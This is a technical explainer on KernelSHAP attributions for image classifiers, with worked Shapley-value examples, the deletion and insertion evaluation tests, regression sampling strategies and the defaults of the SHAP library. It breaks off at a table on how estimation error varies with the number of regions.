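# KernelSHAP for image classifiers and its relation to the deletion test

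## Masked images, Shapley values and the deletion test

KernelSHAP is a method for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. An image classifier gives a picture a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "mountain bike", and KernelSHAP estimates how much each part of the picture contributed to one of those scores. It does this by running the classifier on many copies of the picture, each with different parts hidden. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP as a way to estimate Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part.

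The deletion test evaluates explanations of this kind, which rank the parts of an image by importance. It hides the parts in that order, most important first, and measures how fast the class score falls. The faster it falls, the better the explanation is rated. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau et al., 2022) compares over a dozen such metrics and describes deletion as the oldest and best known of them.

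### From an image to a game

An attribution map gives every part of an image a number for its importance to one class score. People usually view it as a heatmap over the image. Such a map can help developers find faults they could fix. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of a photograph of several sheep in which a standard classifier, ResNet50, also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suspect that the training data held few black sheep.

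KernelSHAP can compute the map just by running the classifier on chosen images. It doesn't need the classifier's internals, such as its gradients, which some other methods use. Each run is a query, and the query budget is the number of runs allowed for one explanation.

Masking methods commonly group pixels into regions to limit the number of queries to the model. A typical input measures 224 by 224 pixels, and 50,176 pixels are far too many to hide and show in every combination. Petsiuk and colleagues also warn that masking pixels independently can act like an adversarial attack, where a slight change to the input swings the score. The regions are either the squares of a grid or "superpixels", patches of adjoining pixels that a segmentation algorithm groups together. Each region is a single feature that is either visible or masked. Grouping lowers the resolution of the explanation, because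 every pixel in a region receives the same value, and a region that straddles the edge of an object cannot separate the object from its background. Petsiuk and colleagues blame superpixels for the weaker maps they got from LIME, an earlier method that also fits a linear model to masked copies of an image.

Most classifiers cannot accept an image with a missing region, so something must replace the hidden pixels. This replacement is called the masking baseline. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reviews 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and their choices of baseline vary widely. Several set the hidden pixels to zero. LIME uses a default colour such as grey, others blur the region, and one fills it with plausible content from a generative model. Standard KernelSHAP averages the classifier's output over fills drawn from other data, so with only one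 baseline image it runs the classifier once per mask.

These fills differ in how much they remove. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove a region, since the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones, and something large and smooth, such as a mountain, remains visible. The choice of fill can change which regions rank highest.

Once the regions and the baseline are fixed, the classifier becomes a game. Number the regions 1 to $d$ and call the full set $D$. A coalition $S$ is the set of regions left visible in one masked copy, and $v(S)$ is the class score for that copy. With a single baseline image $b$,

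$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score for the chosen class, $x_S$ the original pixels of the visible regions and $b_{\bar S}$ the baseline pixels everywhere else. The vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, in which $v(S)$ is what a group of players earns by working together. Here the players are regions and the earnings are class score. The score may be a probability or the raw number (the "logit") from which the classifier computes the probability.

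The explanation uses only this masking game. A different baseline gives a different $v$, and so a different game, for the same classifier and photograph. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the choice of $v$ is often the most consequential modelling decision in Shapley-based attribution.

### The Shapley value

The game holds one number for every coalition, and an attribution map has room for one number per region. The Shapley value of region $i$ compresses the game as follows:

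$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket on the right is the change in the class score when region $i$ joins the coalition $S$, and the other factors weight that change. Suppose we start with every region masked, reveal the regions one at a time in a random order, and credit each region with the change in score when it appears. The Shapley value is a region's average credit over all possible orders. The number of regions revealed before region $i$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $d-1$, which gives the factor $1/d$. For any given number, every set of that many other regions is equally likely, which gives the binomial coefficient.

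What recommends this average over others is a set of four axioms, which no other rule satisfies together:

- *Efficiency*: the values of all regions add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, the score of the whole image minus the score of the fully masked one.
- *Symmetry*: two regions that change the score by the same amount whenever they join a coalition receive the same value.
- *Dummy*: a region that never changes the score receives zero.
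- *Additivity*: if one game is the sum of two others, each region's value in it is the sum of its values in those two.

Because of efficiency, the values sum to the difference in class score between the full image and the fully masked one. A value of 1.25 therefore means 1.25 points of class score. Additivity is useful when a system adds up the scores of several classifiers, because their explanations then add up too. However, the axioms only determine how to divide the total in a given game, not whether painting a region grey was a sensible way to hide it.

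Calculating exact Shapley values for an arbitrary classifier requires scoring all $2^d$ coalitions, because every coalition has a non-zero weight in the formula and its score cannot be deduced from the others. Three regions need 8 queries, but a 7-by-7 grid has 49 regions and needs about 560 trillion, which would take close to 18,000 years at a thousand queries a second. In practice, people estimate the values instead. KernelSHAP does this by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of coalitions.

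### A game with three regions

A small game makes all this concrete. The numbers come from an example by Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*. Suppose that the class is a species of seabird, that region 1 holds the bird's face, region 2 its wing and region 3 the water behind it, and that the classifier returns these raw scores:

| Visible regions | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
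|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score $v$ | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |

There are six orders in which to reveal three regions. In the order 1, 2, 3, the face takes the score from 0 to 3, the wing from 3 to 3.5, and the water from 3.5 to 4.5, so the credits are 3, 0.5 and 1. The other five work in the same way:

| Order of revealing | Credit to region 1 | Credit to region 2 | Credit to region 3 |
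|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **2.25** | **1.25** | **1** |

The three values add up to 4.5, the score of the whole image, as efficiency requires.

The water earns 1 point whenever it appears. The face earns 3 points if it comes before the wing and only 1.5 if it comes after, and the wing likewise drops from 2 points to 0.5 when the face is already visible. Alone they are worth 3 and 2, which would make 5 together, but the pair scores 3.5. The shortfall is their interaction:

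$$v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\varnothing) = 3.5 - 3 - 2 + 0 = -1.5.$$

In general, the interaction of a group of regions, which game theorists call its Harsanyi dividend, is the part of the group's joint effect that its smaller subsets do not account for. A negative interaction between two regions means that their evidence partly overlaps. For example, once the bird's face is visible, revealing the wing adds little to the score. A positive interaction means that the two regions' joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. In this game, only regions 1 and 2 interact. Regions 1 and 3 together score 3 + 1, regions 2 and 3 score 2 + 1, and the score of the full image includes no further interaction among all three.

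Interactions also give a quicker way to compute the Shapley values, which split each interaction equally among the regions involved. Regions 1 and 2 each get half of their −1.5 interaction, so their values are 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Region 3's value remains 1.

Occlusion takes less computation because it skips the averaging and masks one region at a time from the full image. The score would fall by 1.5 without the face, 0.5 without the wing and 1 without the water, so the water would outrank the wing. Revealing each region alone on a blank image gives 3, 2 and 1, which puts the wing second. The rankings differ entirely because the face and wing overlap, so the wing adds only 0.5 when the face is visible but 2 when it is masked. Covert and colleagues note that occlusion can give nearly zero to every feature in a redundant group, even when the group as a whole is important. The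 Shapley value avoids this by averaging over cases where the other features are visible and cases where they are masked, but that does not make its ranking right for every purpose.

### The deletion and insertion scores

Different attribution methods often produce different maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. There is no independent record of which regions mattered to a neural network, so the maps cannot be checked against one. Comparing them with outlines that people have drawn around the objects would penalise a correct map of a classifier that relies on something outside the object. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, for example, a faithful map should highlight the road.

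The deletion test avoids this by measuring how the classifier's own score changes as parts of the image are replaced. It developed from "pixel flipping", a test on small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, as *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) recounts. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs. They replaced 9-by-9-pixel squares with random noise, starting at the top of each map's ranking and stopping after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They scored each map by the average drop from the original class score over those steps, with higher being better, and averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They used noise because they wanted to count a region as relevant only if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowered the class score. They stopped early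 because they cared about the top of the ranking, not the order of regions that hardly matter.

Petsiuk and colleagues gave the test the form that most people now mean by "deletion". Their procedure for one image runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the score of the class.
2. Set the most important pixels that remain, a fixed number per step, to zero.
3. Run the classifier again and record the new score.
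4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the whole image is blank.
5. Plot the recorded scores against the fraction of the image removed, and take the area under the curve.

That area is the deletion score, and lower is better. If the class score stayed at 1 until a quarter of the image had been deleted and then dropped straight to 0, the deletion score would be 0.25. The four methods that Petsiuk and colleagues compared on ResNet50 had average deletion scores between 0.108 and 0.142. Their own method, RISE, had the lowest. It also masks the image, and it rates each pixel by the average class score over the random masks that leave that pixel visible.

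The insertion score instead starts from a degraded image, restores the original pixels from most to least important, and takes the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a heavily blurred copy, because an oval patch of real pixels on a plain canvas can look like a balloon to a classifier. They used a constant value for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so blurring would hardly lower the classifier's score.

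In the seabird game each step can mask one region, assuming that the regions are of equal size. The Shapley ranking is 1, 2, 3. Masking in that order leaves first regions 2 and 3, then region 3, then nothing, and the scores run 4.5, 3, 1, 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives the area

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{4.5+3}{2} + \frac{3+1}{2} + \frac{1+0}{2}\right) \approx 2.08.$$

With the same ranking and baseline, the insertion values are 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which give a score of about 2.92. The reverse ranking, 3, 2, 1, also has a *deletion* score of about 2.92, because revealing regions from the top of a list passes through the same coalitions as masking them from the bottom. The equality no longer holds when the two scores use different baselines, as they do in RISE.

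Neither score uses the sizes of the attributions, only their order. Values of 2.25, 1.25 and 1 produce the same curves as values of 100, 2 and 1.9, since both sets put the regions in the same order. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) demonstrated this in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* by rescaling the values of a real map to make it more and more sharply focused while preserving the ranking. The resulting maps looked quite different but had identical deletion and insertion scores. The test therefore ignores a considerable part of the information in Shapley values. Efficiency, the axiom that makes the values add up to the class score, affects the result only through its effect on the order.

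Gomez and colleagues also object that a half-masked photograph is out of distribution, meaning unlike the images the classifier was trained on, and that the score may fall partly for this reason. They tested this on photographs of birds and found that by the time 40% of an image was black, the network's internal representation of it was already far from those of ordinary photographs. The objection also applies to KernelSHAP, which queries the classifier with the same kind of masked images.

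KernelSHAP and the deletion test both replace regions with a baseline and record the class score. With the same regions, baseline and score, they evaluate the same game $v$. In the seabird game, the deletion curve uses four of the eight coalitions, along a single path from the whole image to the blank one, while the Shapley values average over all six paths and use all eight. Lundberg and Lee derived KernelSHAP from the axioms without reference to any removal test, and they cannot have tuned it to the RISE scores, which appeared a year later, but its construction could still favour it on the deletion test.

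## How KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression

KernelSHAP approximates the masking game with a sum. Each region gets one number, and the predicted score for a masked copy is the score of the blank image plus the numbers of all visible regions. Real classifiers' scores rarely fit such a sum exactly. In the seabird game, the face and the wing together add less to the score than the sum of what each adds alone. But Lundberg and Lee proved that, with the right weights on the approximation errors, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values.

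### The algorithm

For one image and one class, the method runs as follows:

1. Divide the image into $d$ regions and choose a masking baseline.
2. Run the classifier on the intact image and on the fully masked one, which gives $v(D)$ and $v(\varnothing)$.
3. Draw a number of coalitions between these two extremes. Write each as a row of $d$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for every visible region.
4. Build the masked copy for each row and run the classifier on it to get $v(S)$.
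5. Weight each coalition of $s$ regions by the Shapley kernel,

$$\mu(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

6. Find the coefficients $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ that minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{S}\mu(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i=v(D)-v(\varnothing).$$

7. Colour every pixel of region $i$ according to $\beta_i$.

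The kernel formula divides by zero when $s=0$ or $s=d$. Lundberg and Lee treat this as an infinite weight, so the fit must match the model's output exactly on the blank and the intact image. This is why step 6 includes a constraint. The constraint makes the coefficients add up to the right total even when the individual estimates are poor, and it leaves only $d-1$ of them free. Olsen and Jullum (2024) explain in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* that some implementations skip the constraint and instead give the two extreme coalitions a very large finite weight, such as a million.

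Step 4 accounts for nearly all of the computation. With 50 regions and 2,000 coalitions, the regression takes a few million multiplications, fewer than a single pass through a typical image network.

### Why the full regression is exact

Suppose for now that the budget covers every coalition. For any two regions $i$ and $j$, raising $\beta_i$ slightly and lowering $\beta_j$ by the same amount leaves the total unchanged, so the constraint still holds. The regression's prediction changes only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two regions. At the best fit, no such shift can reduce the error, so the weighted errors of the coalitions that contain $i$ but not $j$ must have the same sum as those of the coalitions that contain $j$ but not $i$.

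We can match these coalitions in twos. For every set $T$ of other regions there is one coalition $T\cup\{i\}$ and one coalition $T\cup\{j\}$, and since they have the same size, they have the same weight. Solving for the difference between the coefficients gives

$$\beta_i-\beta_j=\frac{\sum_{T}\mu(|T|+1)\,\bigl(v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr)}{\sum_{T}\mu(|T|+1)}.$$

This is a weighted average of what happens to the class score when region $i$ takes the place of region $j$. Any weights that depend only on coalition size would give an average of this form. The Shapley kernel is the one that gives every size of $T$ an equal say. Writing out the factorials shows that

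$$\mu(t+1)=\frac{1}{d\binom{d-2}{t}},$$

and since there are $\binom{d-2}{t}$ sets $T$ of size $t$, each size has a total weight of $1/d$. There are $d-1$ possible sizes, so

$$\beta_i-\beta_j=\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{T}\binom{d-2}{|T|}^{-1}\bigl(v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr).$$

The last step is to check that the Shapley values differ by the same amount. In the formula for $\phi_i-\phi_j$, the scores of coalitions that contain both regions or neither cancel out. The score $v(T\cup\{i\})$ appears twice: once in $\phi_i$, when $i$ joins $T$, and once in $\phi_j$ with a minus sign, when $j$ joins $T\cup\{i\}$. Subtracting turns that minus into a plus, and the two weights add up to

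$$\frac{1}{d}\binom{d-1}{t}^{-1}+\frac{1}{d}\binom{d-1}{t+1}^{-1}=\frac{1}{d-1}\binom{d-2}{t}^{-1},$$

which is the weight in the regression. So all differences between coefficients equal the differences between Shapley values. The coefficients also have the same total as the Shapley values, because of the constraint, and therefore every coefficient is a Shapley value.

It also follows from this argument that one region ranks above another in Shapley value if showing it instead of the other raises the class score on average. The average gives equal weight to each possible number of other visible regions.

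In the seabird game, with three regions, the kernel gives $2/(3\cdot1\cdot2)=1/3$ for coalitions of one region and the same for coalitions of two. Replacing the wing with the face adds 1 point on the blank image (3 instead of 2) and 1 point beside the water (4 instead of 3), so $\beta_1-\beta_2=1$. Replacing the water with the wing adds 1 point on the blank image but costs 0.5 beside the face, which averages 0.25. The three coefficients must add up to 4.5, so they are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. These are the Shapley values, although the sum fits the game rather badly:

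| Visible regions | Class score | Fitted sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

The errors come from the interaction of −1.5 between face and wing, which no sum of separate numbers can reproduce. They balance out when the regression includes all six coalitions, so they don't distort the Shapley values, but they may not balance out when it includes only some of the coalitions.

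### A smaller budget

Suppose the budget allows only two queries besides the blank and intact images, one showing only region 1 and the other only region 3. The scores are 3 and 1, so the fit sets $\beta_1=3$ and $\beta_3=1$, and the constraint leaves 0.5 for region 2, the wing. The wing drops from second place to last because the fit credits the face, region 1, with everything the two regions share.

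Most choices of two coalitions give the wrong ranking. There are 15 ways to pick two of the six intermediate coalitions. Three of them leave the fit undetermined, because the two coalitions are complements (such as region 1 alone, and regions 2 and 3 together) and do not show how to divide the credit within the larger one. Of the other twelve, only the pair of region 1 alone and region 2 alone gives the right ranking, with estimates of 3, 2 and −0.5. Yet the twelve sets of estimates average to exactly the true Shapley values, 2.25, 1.25 and 1.

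### Which coalitions to query

With 50 regions there are about $10^{15}$ coalitions, and the kernel treats them very unequally:

| Number of visible regions | Number of coalitions | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 49 | 100 | 22.8% |
| 2 or 48 | 2,450 | 11.6% |
| 3 or 47 | 39,200 | 7.9% |
| 10 or 40 | 20.5 billion | 2.8% |
| 25 | 126 trillion | 0.9% |

A coalition with one visible region has about 32 trillion times the weight of a coalition with 25. This is because every coalition size has the same total weight in the comparison of two regions, and small and large sizes have fewer coalitions to divide it among. The 100 coalitions that show or hide a single region therefore have almost a quarter of the total weight in the regression.

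The obvious way to sample coalitions is to draw each with probability proportional to its kernel weight, by first drawing a size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$ and then a random set of $s$ regions. Every draw then gets equal weight in the regression, because the kernel has already determined how often each coalition is drawn. Olsen and Jullum found that using the plain kernel weights for the sampled coalitions performs poorly unless the sample includes nearly all coalitions.

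Drawing coalitions at random wastes queries on the smallest and largest ones. With 50 regions, about 228 of 1,000 draws would fall on the 100 coalitions of size 1 or 49, but would still miss about ten of them. Repeated draws add no information, because the classifier returns the same score each time. It is better to query all 100 once and draw at random only from the rest, as the main software does.

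KernelSHAP can also sample coalitions from a different distribution and correct for it in the weights. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) recommend drawing every coalition size equally often. They base this on each coalition's "leverage score", which measures how strongly its row can influence the regression. For KernelSHAP, this score depends only on how many coalitions have the same size. To keep the regression target the same, a sampled coalition of one region must then be weighted about 13 times as heavily as one of 25 regions.

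### Bias, variance and when to stop

How far off is the estimate likely to be? Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, separate the error into bias, which is the distance between the average estimate and the truth, and variance, which is the scatter around that average. They write the fit in terms of two averages over the $n$ sampled rows $z$:

$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum z z^{\top},\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum z\,\bigl(v(z)-v(\varnothing)\bigr).$$

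The matrix $\hat A$ shows how often each pair of regions appears together in the sample, and $\hat b$ shows how high the score is when each region is visible. Both converge to their true values as the sample grows, so the coefficients converge to the Shapley values. It is harder to say whether the coefficients are unbiased in a small sample, because the solution multiplies $\hat b$ by the inverse of $\hat A$, and both depend on the same random draws.

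However, one can calculate $A$ exactly instead of estimating it, because the sampling probabilities are known. Every diagonal entry is 1/2, because a region is visible in half of all draws on average, and all other entries share one value, which is 1/6 for three regions. Covert and Lee used this exact matrix to obtain a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP, but it performed much worse than the original. In 250 repeated runs on a prediction from a census dataset, the original had virtually no bias and far lower variance.

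The seabird game suggests why. After queries on region 1 alone and region 3 alone, the ordinary fit gives 3, 0.5 and 1, while the unbiased version gives 4, −0.5 and 1, which is further from the truth. The sample never includes region 2. The ordinary fit accounts for this through $\hat A$, but the unbiased version uses the exact matrix, which corresponds to region 2 being visible half of the time. If a classifier simply added up the evidence from each region, the ordinary fit would be exact as soon as the sampled coalitions determined the coefficients, whereas the unbiased version would still vary from sample to sample.

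Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, settled the open question about bias by showing that KernelSHAP cannot, strictly speaking, be unbiased. However many coalitions one draws, there is a small chance that they are too alike to determine all the coefficients, in which case there is no single estimate. Their second result is more useful in practice. They proved that the estimation error approaches a normal distribution whose standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, which Covert and Lee had only observed. Halving the error takes four times as many queries. In a test with four features, the theoretical error matched the measured one from 256 draws upward. But four features have only 14 intermediate coalitions, so those draws covered all of them many times over, which is very different from making 2,000 draws from $10^{15}$ coalitions.

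A user can estimate the error during a run. Covert and Lee propose computing several independent estimates from small batches of $m$ coalitions, then multiplying their variance by $m/n$ to get the variance for the full sample of $n$ coalitions. They suggest stopping once the largest standard deviation is below a fraction $t$ of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values, for example 1%. Since the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, the user can also forecast how many more queries are needed to reach that threshold.

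This rule works for reading the values themselves, but it is loose for ranking regions. If 50 regions have evenly spaced values, neighbours in the ranking differ by only about 2% of the full range. With a standard deviation of 1% of that range on each value, many neighbours would still swap places between runs.

### Complementary pairs

A simple change to the sampling makes a large difference. Whenever Covert and Lee draw a coalition, they also query its complement, the copy in which the visible and masked regions trade roles. They then counted how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy on four datasets, relative to the fastest version:

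| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairing made the original KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. All four datasets were tabular, so the speedup may well be different for an image classifier.

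In the seabird game, take the pair of region 1 alone and regions 2 and 3 together. The first score, 3, is a direct estimate of $\beta_1$. The second gives another one: regions 2 and 3 score 3 out of 4.5, which leaves 1.5 for region 1. Least squares takes the mean, 2.25. The pair of region 2 alone and regions 1 and 3 together gives 2 and 0.5 for the wing, with a mean of 1.25, and the constraint leaves 1 for the water. Four intermediate queries out of six have produced the exact Shapley values. (The unbiased version gets 2, 0.5 and 2 from the same four queries.)

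To see why this works, suppose any two regions have an interaction $I$. A coalition $S$ and its complement give two estimates of the total credit of $S$, $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$ and $v(D)-v(D\setminus S)$. Both estimates include all of $I$ if $S$ contains both regions, and none of it if $S$ contains neither. If $S$ contains only one of the regions, the first estimate includes none of $I$ and the second includes all of it, so their mean includes $I/2$. The mean therefore includes $I/2$ for each of the two regions in $S$. The regression can fit this sum of separate contributions perfectly, and the Shapley value divides an interaction in the same way.

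Mayer and Wüthrich proved the general result. If a game has no interactions among three or more regions, paired KernelSHAP is exact for any choice of coalitions that includes $d-1$ linearly independent ones (none is a weighted sum of the others). A 7-by-7 grid would then need 96 intermediate queries plus the two extremes, instead of 560 trillion. For example, one could show each of 48 regions alone on the blank image, hide each of them alone in the intact image, and average the two effects. If different choices of such coalitions give different estimates, the game must contain interactions among three or more regions.

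Image classifiers will often fail this test. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle only when three separate regions, the two wheels and the frame, are all visible, and their joint effect is $I$. The averaging gives $I/2$ both to a coalition with one of these regions and to a coalition with two, whereas an exact division would give them $I/3$ and $2I/3$. The regression can then no longer fit every pair, and the estimate again depends on which coalitions are sampled.

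Fumagalli and colleagues showed that pairing still helps in such games, and how. Their method, PolySHAP, adds terms to the sum for chosen groups of regions. Each term counts only when the whole group is visible, and the method later divides its coefficient equally among the group's members. They proved that this returns the exact Shapley values when the regression covers all coalitions, whichever groups are chosen. With a limited sample, adding terms tends to improve the estimates because it leaves less of the game unexplained. With 50 regions, including a term for every pair adds 1,225 coefficients, and the method needs at least as many queries as it has coefficients in total.

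Their main theorem is that, for every game, the larger regression gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as ordinary KernelSHAP when the sample consists of complementary pairs and determines all of these coefficients. Pairing thus has the full benefit of modelling all two-region interactions without fitting any of them. Mayer and Wüthrich's exactness result is a special case, since a formula with all the pair terms fits their games perfectly.

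Improving on paired KernelSHAP in this way therefore requires interactions among three regions, and 50 regions have 19,600 such interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues include only some of them when the budget is small. They also observed that with paired samples, adding all four-region terms to a formula that has all three-region terms does not change the estimated Shapley values. They conjecture that the same holds for every step from an odd order to the next even order, but have proved it only for the step from one to two.

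Mayer and Wüthrich proved that pairing never increases the variance in large samples, but they compared $n$ coalitions with $n$ pairs, which take twice as many queries. For the same number of queries, pairing gives a lower variance if the part of the error that cancels within a pair is larger than the part that remains. This is likely when two-region interactions dominate, but it could fail when three-region interactions do. Covert and Lee accounted for the extra queries, but their guarantee applies to the unbiased version and requires a condition on the game.

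Paired KernelSHAP can also misestimate the values of regions that interact with nothing, because errors from interactions elsewhere in the image affect them. Mayer and Wüthrich built a game with five features in which the first two interact only with each other. The exact value of the first was −0.815, but paired KernelSHAP estimated −0.859 from 100 random draws. Permutation sampling, which reveals the features one at a time in a random order and then again in the reverse order, got the first two features' values right from a single order and its reverse. It isn't clearly the better method, though. Each such run needs about $2d$ queries, compared with two for a pair of coalitions, and in a test with ten features KernelSHAP had the lower error for the same number of queries.

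### What the software computes

Most people run KernelSHAP through an existing library, whose default settings affect the ranking. The best-known library is SHAP, the Python package that accompanies Lundberg and Lee's paper. For $d$ regions, its KernelExplainer makes $2d+2048$ queries by default, or 2,148 for 50 regions. The $2d$ term equals the number of coalitions that show only one region or hide only one.

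Olsen and Jullum describe how version 0.46.0 uses this budget. It starts with the coalitions of size 1 and $d-1$ and checks whether random sampling would be expected to draw each of them at least once. If so, it queries all of them, gives them their exact kernel weights, and moves on to sizes 2 and $d-2$. At the first pair of sizes that fails the check, it switches to drawing the remaining coalitions at random. With ten regions and 100 queries, it includes all 20 coalitions of size 1 or 9, but the remaining 80 queries fall short of the 248 needed for the next step. With 50 regions and the default budget, it also completes only the first step. Including every coalition of size 2 or 48 would require a budget of about 16,000.

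The package draws the remaining coalitions in complementary pairs, with one exception. When $d$ is even, it leaves coalitions of exactly half the regions unpaired, and Olsen and Jullum could not tell whether this was deliberate. They also found a source of avoidable noise. The package weights each sampled coalition by how often it came up, so of two equally important coalitions one may count double by chance. They replace this count with its expected value, given that the coalition came up at all:

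$$w_S\propto\frac{p_S}{1-(1-2p_S)^{L/2}},$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of drawing $S$ and $L$ the number of draws. With this change and consistent pairing, they needed 5 to 50% fewer coalitions for the same accuracy on tabular data.

Feature selection affects a ranking more than any other setting. Before the final regression, SHAP can run a lasso, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients (an "L1" penalty) that shrinks small ones to exactly zero. It then refits the regions with nonzero coefficients without the penalty. Up to version 0.46, SHAP by default used a statistical criterion to choose how many regions to keep, and skipped the selection once the sample covered at least 20% of all coalitions. Since version 0.47.0, it has kept ten regions by default.

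With a limit of ten features, 40 of the regions in a 50-region image receive a value of zero, whatever they contribute, though ten may be enough for a table with a dozen columns. The map does not rank these 40 regions, so a deletion test would mask them in whatever order the sorting routine leaves them. Regions that lower the class score belong at the very end of the ranking, but they also receive zero unless they are among the ten. As the documentation describes it, the limit applies even when the budget covers every coalition, so an otherwise exact calculation with 11 regions would still set one of them to zero.

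Selection can also change the order of the regions it keeps, because the refitted values must still add up to the full score. If it kept only the face and the wing in the seabird game, a refit on all the coalitions would give them 2.75 and 1.75, and their order would stay the same. If it kept only the face and the water, they would get 2.875 and 1.625, and the wing would fall from second place to last.

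Tools built on SHAP can apply these settings without the user noticing. DIANNA's *kernelshap_image*, for example, divides an image into about 100 segments, fills the masked ones with a background colour, and uses SHAP for the rest. Unless the user overrides the default in a recent version, about 90 of the 100 segments will receive a value of zero. In Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, another wrapper, users can turn the selection off by setting the option to 0 or False.

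Other libraries implement KernelSHAP differently. The R package *kernelshap* calculates exact values for up to eight features. For more features, it enumerates all coalitions of some sizes and draws others in repeated rounds of paired sampling, using Covert and Lee's method to monitor convergence. The KernelSHAP class in shapiq, a Python library for Shapley values and interactions, pairs sampled coalitions only if the user asks for it. Two studies that report "KernelSHAP" results with 2,000 queries may therefore have used estimators of very different accuracy, and one of them may have ranked only ten regions.

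## What a fixed number of model queries can resolve

With 2,000 queries, KernelSHAP estimates attributions much more reliably for an image split into 50 regions than for one split into 500. Smaller regions can show that a classifier relied on a bird's beak rather than its whole head. But the regression must then divide the same class score among more regions, using the same number of queries.

A KernelSHAP map can be wrong in three ways. Sampling error is the difference between the estimated values and the exact Shapley values of the chosen regions. It can cause ranking error, where the estimates order the regions differently from the exact values. The two are not proportional, since a large sampling error can leave the order intact and a tiny one can swap two regions with nearly equal values. The regions may also be too coarse, and even exact values show no detail smaller than a region.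 More queries reduce sampling and ranking error, but showing finer detail requires smaller regions.

### Smaller regions have smaller values

Changing the regions can also change how much credit a part of the image gets. For the classifier that recognises a bicycle only when both wheels and the frame are visible, each of the three regions gets a third of the joint effect. If the frame is split into two halves, both of them necessary, each of the four regions gets a quarter. The frame then gets half of the credit instead of a third, although the classifier and the photograph are the same. This cannot happen if the finer game has interactions only between pairs of regions, because the values of the pieces then add up to the value of the whole.

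Sampling error depends on the number of regions in a less obvious way. The values always add up to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$, so the average value shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. The error of each estimate does not shrink with it. Suppose we draw $n$ coalitions at random from the Shapley kernel, with $n$ much larger than $d$, and the fitted sum misses the class score by about $\sigma$ on a typical coalition. Standard regression theory then gives each value a standard error of roughly

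$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2H_{d-1}}{n}},\qquad H_{d-1}=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{d-1}.$$

The sum $H_{d-1}$ grows logarithmically, from 3.8 for 25 regions to 6.6 for 400. The table is for 2,000 queries, a class score that rises from 0 on the blank image to 1 on the intact image, and a typical misfit $\sigma$ of 0.1. The last column gives the gap between consecutive values in the ranking if the values are evenly spaced between zero and twice their average.

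| Regions | Average value | Standard error | Gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.008 | 0.00001 |

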